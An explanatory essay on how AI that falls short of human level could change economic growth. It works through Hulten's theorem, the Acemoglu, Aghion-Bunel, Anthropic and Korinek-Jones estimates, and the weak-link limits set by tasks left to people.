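# How far AI short of human level could change economic growth

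## What the question means and the economics it needs

Economic growth is the yearly rise in what a country produces, adjusted for price changes. Over the long run, most of it comes from better technology. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), the Stanford growth economist Charles Jones describes artificial intelligence (AI) as the latest in a series that includes electricity, semiconductors and the internet, and expects it to be the most transformative technology in our lifetime. He nevertheless leaves open whether growth will accelerate or AI will be "business as usual", with incomes rising at their old pace.

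Much of the theory assumes machines that can do everything. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, review models in which AI automates essentially all work, and find that growth speeds up dramatically once machines can build more machines without human help. Economies have not reached that point. A separate question, which is harder to model, is how growth changes while AI does a good deal of paid work and people still have to do the rest.

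### AI short of human level

Current AI falls short of human level unevenly, rather than being slightly worse than a person at everything. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that dates from 1859. Two organisations behind Lean, a language in which computers check proofs, endorsed the result the next day (MoveTheNeedle.news, *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks*, 2026). Yet *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that when the research group Epoch AI tried six models on real tasks from its own office, none met the standard it sets for an employee, including the two models at the top of its general index of AI capability.

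A *task* is a unit of work, such as reviewing a contract, that a person or a machine can do. *AI short of human level* matches or beats people on some paid tasks but cannot do all of them at a competitive cost. *General AI* can do every task that people do for pay, using robots where the work is physical. Proving a famous theorem shows how capable an AI is at one kind of task, but national output depends on how many kinds AI can take over and how much people spend on each. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports a best score of 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index, a set of 240 real freelance projects in 23 fields (Epoch AI, *Remote Labor Index*).

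This is a higher bar for general AI than many writers use. Trammell and Korinek reserve the term "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) for a system that performs all cognitive tasks at least as well as skilled humans, which excludes physical work. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, requires only that an AI be as good as most experts at most intellectual work on a computer. He judges that Anthropic's newest model "almost" meets that test. He also notes that the test omits the physical world, dealings with other people and most actual jobs, in which using a computer is one task among many. A company could therefore be right to announce AGI in Mollick's sense while a large part of the economy still depended on human work.

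The definition also requires that AI do the work "at a competitive cost". If a worker does a job more cheaply than the model, a firm has no reason to switch, and the model's ability at that job adds nothing to output. Anthropic charges $8 for every million tokens (fragments of words) that Fable 5.2 reads and $40 for every million it writes. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) reports that many tasks already cannot justify that price.

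### Output and productivity in one small firm

A hypothetical firm employs ten surveyors who inspect houses for buyers. Each works 1,600 hours a year, or 16,000 hours in total. A survey takes eight hours and sells for $500, so the firm completes 2,000 surveys and takes in $1 million. It pays other businesses $200,000 for fuel, insurance and supplies. The remaining $800,000 is the firm's value added, which is its contribution to gross domestic product (GDP). GDP is the value of everything a country produces in a year, and *GDP per person* is GDP divided by the whole population, including children and the retired. If the ten surveyors and ten dependants were a country, its GDP per person would be $40,000.

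*Labour productivity* is output per hour worked, adjusted for price changes. For the surveyors it is $50. Labour productivity usually moves with GDP per person, but not always. Suppose free AI software lets eight surveyors do the work of ten, and the other two find no new jobs. Labour productivity rises by a quarter, to $62.50 an hour, while GDP per person does not change. Higher output per hour raises national income only if the people whose time AI saves produce something else.

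Now suppose that all ten stay, and that a year later they produce $54 an hour, a rise of 8%. Part of the gain comes from the drones and better instruments the firm has bought, which give each hour of work 15% more capital. Economists call this rise in machines, buildings and software per worker *capital deepening*. To find its contribution, they multiply it by the share of income that goes to the owners of capital. If that share is one third, capital deepening accounts for five of the eight percentage points.

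The other three points are *total factor productivity* (TFP), the part of output growth that neither more labour nor more capital explains. They might come from AI that drafts reports at almost no cost, or from better planning of the day's visits. Because TFP is a residual, nobody can tell from the accounts alone which source it was. Some forecasts give AI's effect on TFP and others its effect on labour productivity. A TFP forecast leaves out whatever firms gain by having more equipment, so the two kinds of forecast are comparable only after someone adds that gain back.

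### A one-time gain, faster growth, or an explosion

A *level effect* is a one-time gain in output that leaves long-run growth unchanged. *Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) illustrates it with the light bulb. Workers with good light saw better and had fewer accidents, and productivity grew faster while workplaces were installing bulbs. Once every workplace had them, the extra growth stopped, but the gain in output per hour remained.

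Raising growth by a percentage point or so for some years takes more than one such gain. Baily and colleagues point to the electric dynamo, which is a *general-purpose technology*: most industries use it, it keeps improving, and it prompts further inventions. Factories gained immediately when they replaced belts with wires and motors, and again when they found that machines without belts could be laid out more flexibly. Each follow-on invention adds another gain, as the light bulb did, and because the gains overlap, growth stays up for longer. The microscope belongs to another class of technology, which makes research itself more efficient. Baily and colleagues judge that generative AI, which produces text, code and images, has features of both the dynamo and the microscope. They add that economies have historically taken a long time to absorb such technologies. Measured productivity can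 even fall at first, while firms invest in reorganising around a new technology, and then rise, a pattern called the *productivity J-curve*.

A *growth effect* is a permanent rise in the yearly growth rate. In a *growth explosion*, the rate keeps rising, so each doubling of output takes less time than the last. In the models that Trammell and Korinek review, an explosion can happen when machines become close enough substitutes for people that capital drives growth on its own. Some output is invested in more machines, the machines produce more output, and technical progress shortens each round.

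The table shows that these paths begin close together and end up far apart. Each line starts from an output per person of 100. The level effect is a gain of 8%, spread evenly over ten years on top of 2% growth. The growth effect permanently raises growth from 2% to 3%. On the explosive path, growth is 2% in the first decade and then doubles every decade, to 4%, 8%, 16% and 32%.

| Path | After 10 years | After 20 years | After 30 years | After 50 years |
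|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% a year, no effect from AI | 122 | 149 | 181 | 269 |
| One-time gain of 8% | 132 | 160 | 196 | 291 |
| 3% a year for good | 134 | 181 | 243 | 438 |
| Growth rate doubles every decade | 122 | 180 | 390 | about 27,600 |

After ten years, output under the one-time gain and under the permanent rise in growth differs by only about 2%, which a single recession could hide. While the one-time gain is arriving, growth runs at about 2.8% a year, which an observer could mistake for the start of a permanent 3%. The explosive path shows no extra growth in its first decade, and by year twenty it has only caught up with the steady 3% path. These paths are stylised, and an actual explosion could start sooner or never. Even so, they show that a few good or bad years of statistics cannot establish which path an economy is on. That also depends on what mechanism produced the figures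 and whether it can continue.

A temporary rise in growth falls between a level effect and a permanent change in the growth rate. If growth rises from 2% to 3% for ten years and then returns to 2%, output stays permanently about 10% higher than it would have been. Looking back, economists would call that a large level effect.

### Two per cent a year for 150 years

Jones stresses that income per person in the United States has grown by about 2% a year for roughly 150 years. At that rate it doubles every 35 years and rises nearly twentyfold over the whole period. Income fell well below this trend in the Great Depression and recovered during and after the Second World War. Over those 150 years Americans adopted electric light, cars, aircraft, antibiotics, computers and the internet. Several of these were general-purpose technologies, and some made research more productive. Jones observes, in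 a passage reproduced in Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), that none of them seems to have changed the long-run rate of growth.

The record supports more than one reading. Perhaps a technology can transform daily life without changing the growth rate, in which case AI may well do the same. Or perhaps growth would have slowed without these inventions, and each new one kept it at 2%. Jones calls this a pessimistic view of AI, but a possible one. It would mean that AI could have an effect even if growth did not rise. If growth without AI would have fallen to 1.5%, AI that held it at 2% would add half a percentage point to annual growth, but a chart of American incomes would show the same straight line as before.

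Trammell and Korinek caution against treating that line as a law. World growth clearly accelerated with the Industrial Revolution, and steady growth looks unusual over a longer span of history. They see no reason to insist that growth cannot accelerate again. That seems right, but one earlier acceleration is little evidence of whether AI in particular will bring another.

The steadiness is also puzzling because machines were taking over human work the whole time. One of the central questions for Aghion, Jones and Jones is how AI, if it is more automation, fits with a century of nearly constant growth. To answer it, economists need a description of production in which machines take over work piece by piece.

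### Production as a set of tasks

In the task view, making anything means completing a set of tasks, each of which can be done by people or machines. Jones and Tonetti (2026) build their account of American growth on this idea in *Past Automation and Future A.I*. In their model, a firm gives a task to a machine when that costs less than using a worker. *Automation* means that AI does the task outright, while *augmentation* means that it helps a worker do the task faster or better. For example, software that turns a surveyor's photographs into a finished report automates the writing, while software that suggests better wording augments it.

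Suppose a surveying firm spends eight hours on each survey, four at the house and four writing the report. AI can help with the writing, so half of the firm's hours are exposed. *Exposure* is the share of work that AI could affect, whether or not anyone uses it. *Adoption* is the share of exposed work that people do with AI. If the surveyors use AI for half of their writing, adoption is 50%, and the firm uses AI in a quarter of its hours.

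Suppose next that adoption is complete and AI makes the writing ten times as fast. A survey now takes 4.4 hours, and the same ten people complete 3,636 a year, up from 2,000. If the writing becomes a hundred times as fast, they complete 3,960. If it takes no time, they complete 4,000, and further improvements in AI writing can't raise that figure because somebody still has to visit the house. The visit is a *weak link*, an essential task that limits total output however fast the other tasks become.

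The example assumes that every survey needs one full visit, but with good enough maps and building records, a buyer might accept a shorter visit and more desk research. The *elasticity of substitution* measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. Suppose the price of desk work halves relative to the price of visits. With an elasticity of 2, firms use four times as much desk work per visit, and their spending on it doubles relative to spending on visits. With an elasticity of 0.5, they use only about 1.4 times as much, and relative spending on desk work falls by nearly 30%. With an elasticity of zero, as in the surveyors' fixed recipe, they use no more desk work per visit than before.

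If the elasticity of substitution between tasks is below one, every task is essential. A surveying firm with unlimited desk work can still complete only a limited number of surveys with a given number of visits, and as desk work gets cheaper, the firm spends a growing share of its money on visits. If the elasticity is above one, enough desk work can replace the visits altogether. Jones and Tonetti set it below one, and much of the disagreement about AI and growth is about whether that is right and which tasks people will still do. If drones could carry out the visits as well, the limit would disappear, since the firm could expand as fast as it could buy drones and computers.

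Jones and Tonetti report that published estimates of how much AI will add to annual total factor productivity growth over the coming decade range from less than 0.1 to 0.7 percentage points. Daron Acemoglu calculated the lower figure in 2024, and Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel obtained the higher one after questioning some of his inputs. In Jones and Tonetti's own simulations, economic growth reaches only 2.5% by 2075 if AI continues the historical pattern of automation, but it explodes around 2060 if the whole economy comes to behave like the computer industry and machines take over the last tasks that hold back output.

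## Adding up the savings on single tasks

Acemoglu's estimate of how much AI will add to productivity is about a tenth of Aghion and Bunel's, yet both come from the same short formula. A growing number of economists use this formula to turn savings on individual tasks into a figure for the whole economy. It is little more than a multiplication, so it is easy to see which assumption produces which forecast.

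### Hulten's theorem

The formula comes from a theorem that the economist Charles Hulten published in 1978. Suppose that markets are competitive and that production has constant returns to scale, so that doubling every input doubles output. If one task then becomes slightly cheaper, TFP rises by that saving multiplied by the task's share of total spending. When several tasks become cheaper, the gains add up:

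TFP gain ≈ the sum, over all tasks, of (share of spending × cost saving)

If a country spends 2% of its GDP on bookkeeping and AI makes bookkeeping 10% cheaper, TFP rises by 0.2%.

When a task gets cheaper, firms use more of it and move workers and equipment around, which changes other prices too. The theorem lets economists ignore these adjustments when the saving is small, because they hardly affect the total. Competitive firms have already arranged their spending so that the last dollar buys as much output in one task as in any other, so moving a few dollars between tasks gains almost nothing.

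A given cost saving raises TFP by the same amount whether AI automates a task or augments the worker who does it. The gain depends heavily on the task's share of GDP. A large saving on translation would transform the work of translators but barely raise national TFP, because translation is a tiny part of GDP.

### Acemoglu's calculation

Acemoglu (2024), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, applies the theorem to the United States over ten years. He estimates the share of GDP that AI will affect and the average saving on that share, each from two pieces of evidence.

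To identify the tasks that AI could affect, he uses ratings from Eloundou and colleagues, who had the language model GPT-4 rate 19,265 tasks from a US catalogue of occupations. He counts a task as exposed only if AI could affect more than half of the activities in it, and weights each occupation by its total wages. Exposed tasks then make up 20% of the wage bill, which he treats as 20% of GDP.

Firms will not find AI worth its cost in all of these tasks. Svanberg and colleagues studied computer vision, software that interprets images, and estimated that firms could profitably automate 23% of the tasks exposed to it. Acemoglu applies their percentage to every kind of exposed task, which leaves 0.20 × 0.23 = 4.6% of GDP. He admits that this is a big assumption and that he has no comparable figure for other kinds of AI. The 23% figure may well be too low, because firms often have to build a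 vision system for one workplace, whereas a single language model can do many kinds of office work.

Acemoglu takes the savings from two experiments. Noy and Zhang found that people with ChatGPT finished short professional writing tasks 40% faster. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond found a 14% gain among customer-service staff with an AI assistant. Acemoglu averages the two and gets 27%. He leaves out a larger gain, 55.8%, that Peng and colleagues measured among programmers, because they tested a single standard exercise of a kind that was common in the AI tool's training data. Wages are only part of what a task costs, so he adjusts for labour's share of costs in the exposed industries. That share is 0.535, which turns a 27% saving on labour into an overall saving of 14.4%.

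Multiplying the two results gives 0.046 × 0.144 = 0.0066. AI raises TFP by 0.66% over the decade, or less than 0.07 percentage points a year.

Many summaries give 0.7% or 0.71% instead. Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) quotes 0.71% from the abstract of Acemoglu's April 2024 draft. The difference comes from the labour share. Aghion and Bunel took a value of 0.57 from Acemoglu in June 2024, and the same multiplication with that value gives 0.71%.

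Acemoglu calls 0.66% an upper bound because he makes no allowance for how few American firms had invested in AI, or for the cost of reorganising work around it. He also tries more generous inputs one at a time. Including the programmers raises the result to 0.89%, and letting the cost of AI fall quickly raises it to about 0.9%. No single plausible change makes the effect large, so getting a much bigger number requires changing several inputs at once.

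Acemoglu then argues that even 0.66% is probably too high, because the experiments covered *easy-to-learn* tasks. Someone can reliably observe the outcome of these tasks, and the link between what the worker does and that outcome is fairly simple. Boiling an egg is one of his examples. Finding the cause of a persistent cough is hard to learn, because the right answer depends on the patient's history and often nobody confirms it. An AI that learns such a task has to copy what doctors usually do, so he expects it to perform about as well as an average doctor.

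Acemoglu classifies 73% of the exposed tasks as easy. For the rest he assumes a labour saving of 7%, half of what the customer-service study found, and TFP then rises by only 0.53%. He acknowledges that the 7% is a guess. His distinction between easy and hard tasks is more useful. Easy tasks have a simple link between action and result, and an outcome that can be checked, but some tasks meet only the second condition. Acemoglu notes that AlphaFold, the AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, succeeded at a problem with no simple link between action and result, because researchers could check the answers. Mathematical proofs are similar, since a computer can check every step of a proof that no simple rule would have found. If a checkable outcome is enough by itself, AI will make large savings on more tasks than he classifies as easy.

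### Changing the inputs

Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, keep Acemoglu's formula and question three of its four inputs.

| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks exposed to AI | 0.20 | 0.60 | 3.0 |
| Share of those in which AI pays for itself | 0.23 | 0.50 | 2.2 |
| Average saving on labour | 0.27 | 0.40 | 1.5 |
| Labour's share of costs | 0.535 | 0.57 | 1.1 |
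| TFP gain over ten years | 0.66% | 6.8% | 10.3 |

Spread over ten years, 6.8% is 0.68 percentage points a year. (The formula in their paper mistakenly multiplies by ten here instead of dividing.) Combining the lowest values they consider reasonable gives 0.07 points, and combining the highest gives 1.24.

Their second input is the most persuasive. Acemoglu's 23% is based on the cost of computer vision at the time of the study, and computing has been getting about 22% cheaper each year. At that rate, Svanberg and colleagues project that AI would pay for itself in about half of the exposed tasks within a decade. Acemoglu replies that firms also have to pay for programmers and data, which is a reason to expect a share below 50%, but still above 23%.

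The labour saving is also uncertain. Aghion and Bunel point out that the customer-service staff gained 14% in their first month with the assistant, but about 25% once they were used to it. Replacing 14% with 25% in Acemoglu's average, and changing nothing else, gives a TFP gain of 0.80%.

The largest change, in exposure, is harder to defend. The 60% comes from Pizzinelli and colleagues, who looked at the abilities that jobs require rather than their tasks. They counted far more work as exposed, and AI presumably helps less with much of the work that only their broader method picks up. Aghion and Bunel triple the range of tasks, so they ought to lower the average saving. Instead they raise it to 40%, a figure from experiments on work that suited AI unusually well, and apply it to all the exposed work.

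Goldman Sachs also assumes that AI will reach most jobs. In March 2023 its economists Briggs and Kodnani forecast that AI would add 1.5 percentage points a year to US productivity growth. They expected AI to substitute for 7% of employment, complement 63% and leave 30% unaffected, according to Cunningham's *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (2025). Their forecast is for labour productivity, so it includes capital deepening. When Acemoglu adds capital to his own TFP estimate, it rises from 0.66% to 1.16% over the decade, or about 0.12 points a year. Goldman's forecast is about 13 times this higher figure and 23 times his TFP estimate.

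Some later estimates exceed Acemoglu's by less. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) compares the published forecasts with its own scenarios. It places the forecasts by Filippucci, Gal and Schief, economists at the OECD, in the same range as its lowest scenario, which is only slightly above Acemoglu's estimate. It groups the forecasts by Aghion and Bunel, Goldman Sachs and the consultancy McKinsey with its middle scenario.

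### Savings measured in conversations

In November 2025 Anthropic estimated the savings from how people actually use AI. Its researchers had Claude judge, for 100,000 of its conversations, how long a professional would need for each task without AI and how long the user had spent with AI. The average task would have taken about 1.4 hours, and AI cut the time by about 80%. The researchers weighted each task by its share of an occupation's working time, which Claude also estimated, and by the occupation's share of all wages. They estimated an extra 1.8 percentage points a year of labour productivity growth over ten years, or 1.1 points of TFP growth.

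Over the decade, this TFP gain is more than sixteen times Acemoglu's. The two estimates differ in how widely they assume AI will be used, as well as in the saving per task. Anthropic assumes that within ten years everyone will use AI for every task in its sample, while Acemoglu assumes that AI will pay for itself in fewer than a quarter of exposed tasks. *AI Economics* (2026), a blog that puts both estimates into one formula, is therefore too simple in attributing the entire gap to the saving per task.

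A rough calculation separates the effect of how much work AI changes from the effect of how much it saves on each task. Anthropic measures savings in logarithms, so a task that takes a fifth of the time counts as a gain of 1.6. To reach 1.8 points a year for ten years, people would have to make that gain on about 11% of all paid work. In Acemoglu's calculation, AI affects 4.6% of work and saves 0.27 on it. Anthropic's coverage is therefore about 2.4 times as wide, and its saving per task is about six times as large. A slightly higher labour share accounts for the rest of the difference.

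The saving per task is also the less certain of the two. The researchers tested Claude's judgement on 1,000 software tasks for which developers had recorded their hours. Its estimates had a correlation of 0.44 with the true times, against 0.50 for the developers' own forecasts. That is a good result for a model that saw only a title and a short description, but it measures only how well Claude estimates the length of a task, not how much time AI saves. The conversations leave out the time users later spent checking and correcting the work, and people tend to bring Claude the jobs they expect it to do well. Anthropic acknowledges both problems, and notes that randomised trials have usually found savings of between 14% and 56%, though one found a loss.

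Some of the estimate's other assumptions make it too low. The researchers counted no gain on tasks missing from their sample and assumed AI would be no better in ten years than it was in 2025.

Anthropic (2026) followed with a report in January, based on Claude usage from November 2025. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts AI productivity forecasts in half*, the company's researchers measured for the first time how often Claude succeeds at what users ask, and found that it failed more often on more complex work. To account for these failures, the company cut its forecast roughly in half, which would put it near 0.9 points a year. Later models probably fail less often, so the right correction today may be smaller.

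### Three scenarios for 2030

Korinek, Jones and colleagues, whose paper Anthropic's research institute published in September 2026, use the same sum for a much nearer date, the start of 2030. They divide the reach of AI into the share of the economy's tasks that it affects and the share of those tasks that people actually do with it:

TFP gain ≈ labour's share of income × share of tasks affected × how widely people use AI on them × gain per use

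In their middle scenario, which they call "substantial", labour earns 60% of income, AI affects 30% of tasks, and people use it for 40% of the work in those tasks. The gain per use is 0.45 in logarithms, so workers or machines get 57% more done for the same cost. The product is 0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45 = 0.032, a TFP gain of about 3%.

| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks affected by AI | 20% | 30% | 50% |
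| Use of AI on those tasks | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Share of all tasks done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Productivity gain per use | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Share of AI use that is automation | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New tasks for people per task automated | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| TFP, compared with no AI | +0.7% | +3.1% | +13.4% |
| GDP, compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth in the year to January 2030 | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
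| Labour's share of income | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |

Without AI, GDP in the model grows by 2% a year and labour's share stays at 60%.

The modest scenario nearly repeats Acemoglu's calculation. AI does 4% of tasks, compared with 4.6% in his, the gain per use is close to his, and TFP rises by 0.7%. The main difference is that the economy gets there by 2030, several years before the end of the ten-year period he considers.

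These scenarios show what would follow if AI did 12% or 30% of the economy's tasks, but they are not forecasts. Korinek and colleagues chose the values for 2030 and attach no probability to any of them. They took the shares of tasks affected from the range that Eloundou and colleagues rated as feasible, and used results from field trials and from firms at the forefront of using AI as the starting point for the gains per use. "These scenarios are not predetermined," co-author Peter McCrory told Axios (Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026)).

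The authors estimate that in mid-2026 AI affects 14% of tasks and that people use it for a tenth of the work in them, or 1.4% of all tasks. Over the next three and a half years, that share would have to roughly triple to reach the modest scenario, grow more than eightfold for the substantial one and about twentyfold for the extreme one. All three scenarios share the same 2026 estimate and hardly differ before 2028, so today's statistics are compatible with any of them.

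Even in the extreme scenario, AI remains well short of general AI. In the model, it affects only what the authors call cognitive occupations (management, professional, sales and office jobs), which employ 62% of American workers. If AI does 30% of all tasks, it does just under half of the work in those occupations. The work of builders, drivers and care assistants does not change, and robots do not improve. If the inputs are right, an economy could grow by 15% in a year while people still did most of its work. However, the authors assume both the rapid spread of AI and the large gain per use, and the model only calculates the consequences.

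A growth rate of 15.4% also depends on AI taking over many tasks in that particular year. Once AI had taken over all the cognitive work it could do, this source of growth would end unless the gain per use kept rising.

### Why GDP rises by more than TFP

In the substantial scenario, GDP rises by 8.3% but TFP by only 3.1%. Most of the difference comes from added capital. When a firm gives an employee's task to AI, it pays for computers and software instead of wages. AI is used for 12% of tasks and automates three quarters of them, or 9% of the work people used to do. New tasks for people offset a quarter of that loss, and capital takes over the remaining 6.75%. This work requires more equipment, and the people who used to do it can produce something else once they have found new jobs.

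By 2030 the capital stock is 13.8% larger than it would have been without AI. Capital earns 40% of income, so capital deepening adds 13.8% × 0.4 = 5.5% to output. The 3.1% from TFP brings the total to 8.6%, and slightly higher unemployment reduces it by about half a point. The result is close to the 8.3% in the full model.

Acemoglu's gains grow in a similar way. He first assumes that capital rises only in proportion to TFP, which multiplies his estimate by 1.75. When he uses a fuller model of how firms invest after automating, his 0.66% gain in TFP becomes a 1.56% gain in GDP, 2.4 times as much. The ratio in the three scenarios is between 2.3 and 2.7. Acemoglu therefore agrees fairly well with Korinek and colleagues about how much a given saving from AI raises GDP, but they disagree about how much AI will save and how soon.

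Korinek and colleagues get the extra capital by assuming that its supply rises by 3% whenever the price of renting it rises by 1%. This is generous for a period as short as five years, and they say that saving at historical rates would produce less. They defend the assumption by arguing that much of the new capital consists of computers for AI, which investors around the world finance and builders can install within a year or two.

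The results depend heavily on this number. If supply rises by only 1% for each 1% rise in the rental price, GDP in the substantial scenario is 6.4% higher instead of 8.3%, and the average wage ends up 1.6% below its path without AI. In the extreme scenario, the GDP gain shrinks from 32% to 21%. If capital is available without limit at an unchanged price, GDP rises by 10% in the substantial scenario and 43% in the extreme one. A shortage of chips, electricity or finance could remove a third of the extreme scenario's gain even if AI were as capable and as widely used as the authors assume.

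As Acemoglu points out, a rise in GDP from extra investment also overstates what households gain, because they give up some consumption to pay for the new capital.

### Where the sum goes wrong

Hulten's theorem is exact only for very small savings, and the surveyors' example shows how badly it can fail for large ones. The surveyors spend half their hours writing reports. If AI makes the writing 2% faster, multiplying that saving by one half gives a gain of 1%, which is right. If AI makes the writing ten times as fast, the gain is 2.3 in logarithms, and half of that is 1.15, which implies that the firm completes more than three times as many surveys. It actually completes 3,636 a year instead of 2,000, or 82% more. The estimate is too high because this calculation assumes that writing still makes up half of the firm's costs, when it has shrunk to about a tenth of the work.

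The same problem affects Anthropic's estimate. An 80% time saving on 11% of work adds up to 1.8 points a year only if those tasks keep the same share of spending as they get cheaper. If every product needs a fixed amount of each task, as in the surveying firm, the same savings are worth about 0.9 points. With the elasticity of substitution that Korinek and colleagues use, 0.5, they are worth about 1.25. The 2030 scenarios therefore use exact solutions of the model. The correction is small in the substantial case, where 3.2% becomes 2.9%. In the extreme case, the simple sum implies a TFP gain of 15.5%, while the full model gives 13.4%, even with a small contribution from faster research.

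New products cause an error in the other direction. The theorem weights each saving by what people already spend, and nobody spends anything on a product that does not exist yet. Suppose AI made it cheap to check a house for damp every week, a service that hardly anyone would buy if a surveyor had to come each time. The theorem would give this service zero weight, however many people later signed up for it.

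New tasks for workers raise the same difficulty. Acemoglu writes that they could add more to productivity than all the savings on existing tasks, but he leaves them out of his main estimate because he sees little sign that AI developers are aiming for them. He adds that some new uses of AI, such as deepfakes and manipulative advertising, would bring in revenue but leave people worse off. Korinek and colleagues include new tasks only as a way for people to regain some of the work lost to AI. New tasks in their model don't create new kinds of products, so even in the extreme scenario people can buy only the kinds of products that were available in 2024.

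Reorganisation is the hardest omission to judge. Anthropic's researchers observe that the largest gains from earlier technologies came when firms changed how they worked, and that nobody can predict such changes from a list of today's tasks. Reorganising is slow and expensive, which is one of Acemoglu's reasons for thinking his estimate is too high for the next ten years. Over a longer period, the gains from reorganising could make the estimate far too low. A surveying firm, for example, could use AI to write its reports faster, or to work out from records and photographs which houses need a visit. The second use would save on visits, a task that an exposure rating would class as one AI cannot do.

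## How the work left to people limits the gain

When AI wrote the surveyors' reports instantly, their firm doubled its output because they spent the hours saved on more visits. Suppose the firm had instead employed five people who only visit houses and five who only write reports. The five writers would then have lost their jobs, and the firm would have completed no more surveys than before. How much an economy gains from automating part of its work depends on how important the remaining work is and whether people can switch to it.

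### When part of the work costs nothing

Jones and Tonetti work out the gain for an extreme case, in which AI does some tasks without limit and at no cost. They sort all tasks into two groups. Let A be the output of the tasks that AI takes over, B the output of all the others, and Y total output. If σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks, then

Y^r = a·A^r + b·B^r, where r = (σ − 1)/σ

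The weights a and b reflect each group's importance. When σ is below one, r is negative. For example, when σ = 0.5, r is −1 and the equation becomes 1/Y = a/A + b/B.

Now let A grow without limit. Because r is negative, A^r shrinks to zero, which leaves

Y_new^r = b·B^r

Output stays finite, because B holds it down. Nobody can observe the weight b, but spending reveals it. In competitive markets each task earns what its last unit adds to output, which makes the B tasks' share of all spending equal to b·(B/Y)^r. If the A tasks took a share s of spending before AI arrived, the B tasks took 1 − s, so b·B^r = (1 − s)·Y^r. Putting this into the previous line and solving for the change in output gives

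Y_new / Y = (1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

The table shows how many times its old level output reaches.

| What becomes free | Share of spending | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 2% | 1.009 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| Cognitive work | one third | 1.19 | 1.50 | 3.38 |
| 95% of all tasks | 95% | 3.6 | 20 | 8,000 |

At σ = 0.5, the gain from a small group of tasks is about equal to its share of spending. Jones used this rule in May 2026 when he said that infinite software would make Americans "just 2% richer". At 0.3, the value he and Tonetti prefer, the gain is under 1%. Their 2% is the share of the publishing industry, which includes software firms but not programmers at banks and retailers. Doubling the share to allow for them would still give a small gain.

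Cognitive work here means anything a remote worker could do on a computer. Jones and Tonetti take labour's share of GDP to be two thirds and assume that half of that share pays for cognitive work. They round the resulting gain down to 18% in their text. In the last row, spending is assumed to be spread evenly over tasks.

Most of these gains come long before the work is free. At σ = 0.3, doubling the amount of cognitive work raises output by 14%, a tenfold increase raises it by 18.9%, and an infinite increase raises it by 19.0%. After an early point, AI that gets better at the same tasks adds almost nothing, so further growth has to come from AI taking on other tasks. Most of the gain from adding tasks comes near the end. Making half of all tasks free raises output by 35%, while going from 95% to 99% doubles output. Jones concludes that growth will not accelerate until AI has removed the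 vast majority of weak links.

### Where the freed workers go

Jones and Tonetti derive their formula "assuming no other changes", which holds B fixed, so nobody adds workers or machines to the remaining tasks. The people who used to do cognitive work and earned half of all labour income produce nothing afterwards, like the surveying firm's writers who cannot visit houses. The figure of 19% is therefore closer to a lower bound than to an estimate of what free cognitive work would be worth.

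Suppose instead that all the freed workers and capital move to the remaining tasks. Those tasks used to occupy a share 1 − s of the economy's resources, valued at market prices, and now they have all of them. B rises by a factor of 1/(1 − s). Since output is proportional to B once the A tasks are free, the total gain is

(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ)) × 1/(1 − s) = (1/(1 − s))^(1/(1 − σ))

With σ = 0 and s = 1/2, the first formula gives no gain and this one gives a doubling, matching the results for the two surveying firms.

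Cognitive work also has an intermediate case, in which AI frees only workers and machines do some of the remaining tasks. If the displaced workers move to the other tasks that people do, labour on those tasks doubles, but the output of the machine tasks doesn't change, so those tasks become a weak link too.

| Cognitive work becomes free, and | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| nobody moves | 1.19 | 1.50 | 3.38 |
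| displaced workers move to other human tasks | 1.48 | 2.00 | 4.68 |
| freed resources expand every remaining task equally | 1.78 | 2.25 | 5.06 |

At σ = 0.3, the gain ranges from 19% to 78%, depending only on how many workers move into the tasks left to people. Spread over 15 years, the lower gain would add about 1.2 percentage points a year to growth and the higher one about 3.9. The extra growth would then stop. In the more extreme case where 95% of tasks become free, output would be between 3.6 and 72 times its old level, again depending on how many workers move.

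The real outcome would lie between the rows, and nearer the top one at first. An accountant who retrains as an electrician needs years to become a good one, and the last row also requires the economy to turn spare labour into extra machines. But over a decade or two, assuming that nobody moves to other work seems much too pessimistic. Jones and Tonetti do not rely on that assumption in their simulations of future growth, where labour concentrates on fewer and fewer tasks as automation spreads.

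### If AI did all remote work

Matthew Barnett reached a far larger figure in an essay for Epoch AI. He used GPT-4o to classify the tasks in a US catalogue of occupations, and it classified 34% of them as work people could do remotely. He then estimated how much output would rise if AI took over all of this work, with the equivalent of 100 to 1,000 times today's number of remote workers. In his pessimistic scenario, with σ = 0.5 and half of the displaced workers moving to other jobs, the economy roughly doubles. In his optimistic scenario, which he considers more likely, σ is 10 and output rises more than tenfold.

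The pessimistic scenario is much closer to Jones and Tonetti than it looks, because the share of work AI does is nearly the same as in their cognitive case. If σ is 0.3 and no displaced workers move to the remaining work, Barnett's 34% share gives a gain of 19%. Raising σ to 0.5 increases the gain to 52%, and if half of the displaced workers also move, it rises to about 90%. Barnett leaves capital out of his production function, so machines cannot become a weak link. His other assumptions are reasonable, and a doubling is a fair estimate for a world in which AI can do all remote work and people have had time to adjust. AI that completes 41% of freelance projects is well short of doing all remote work.

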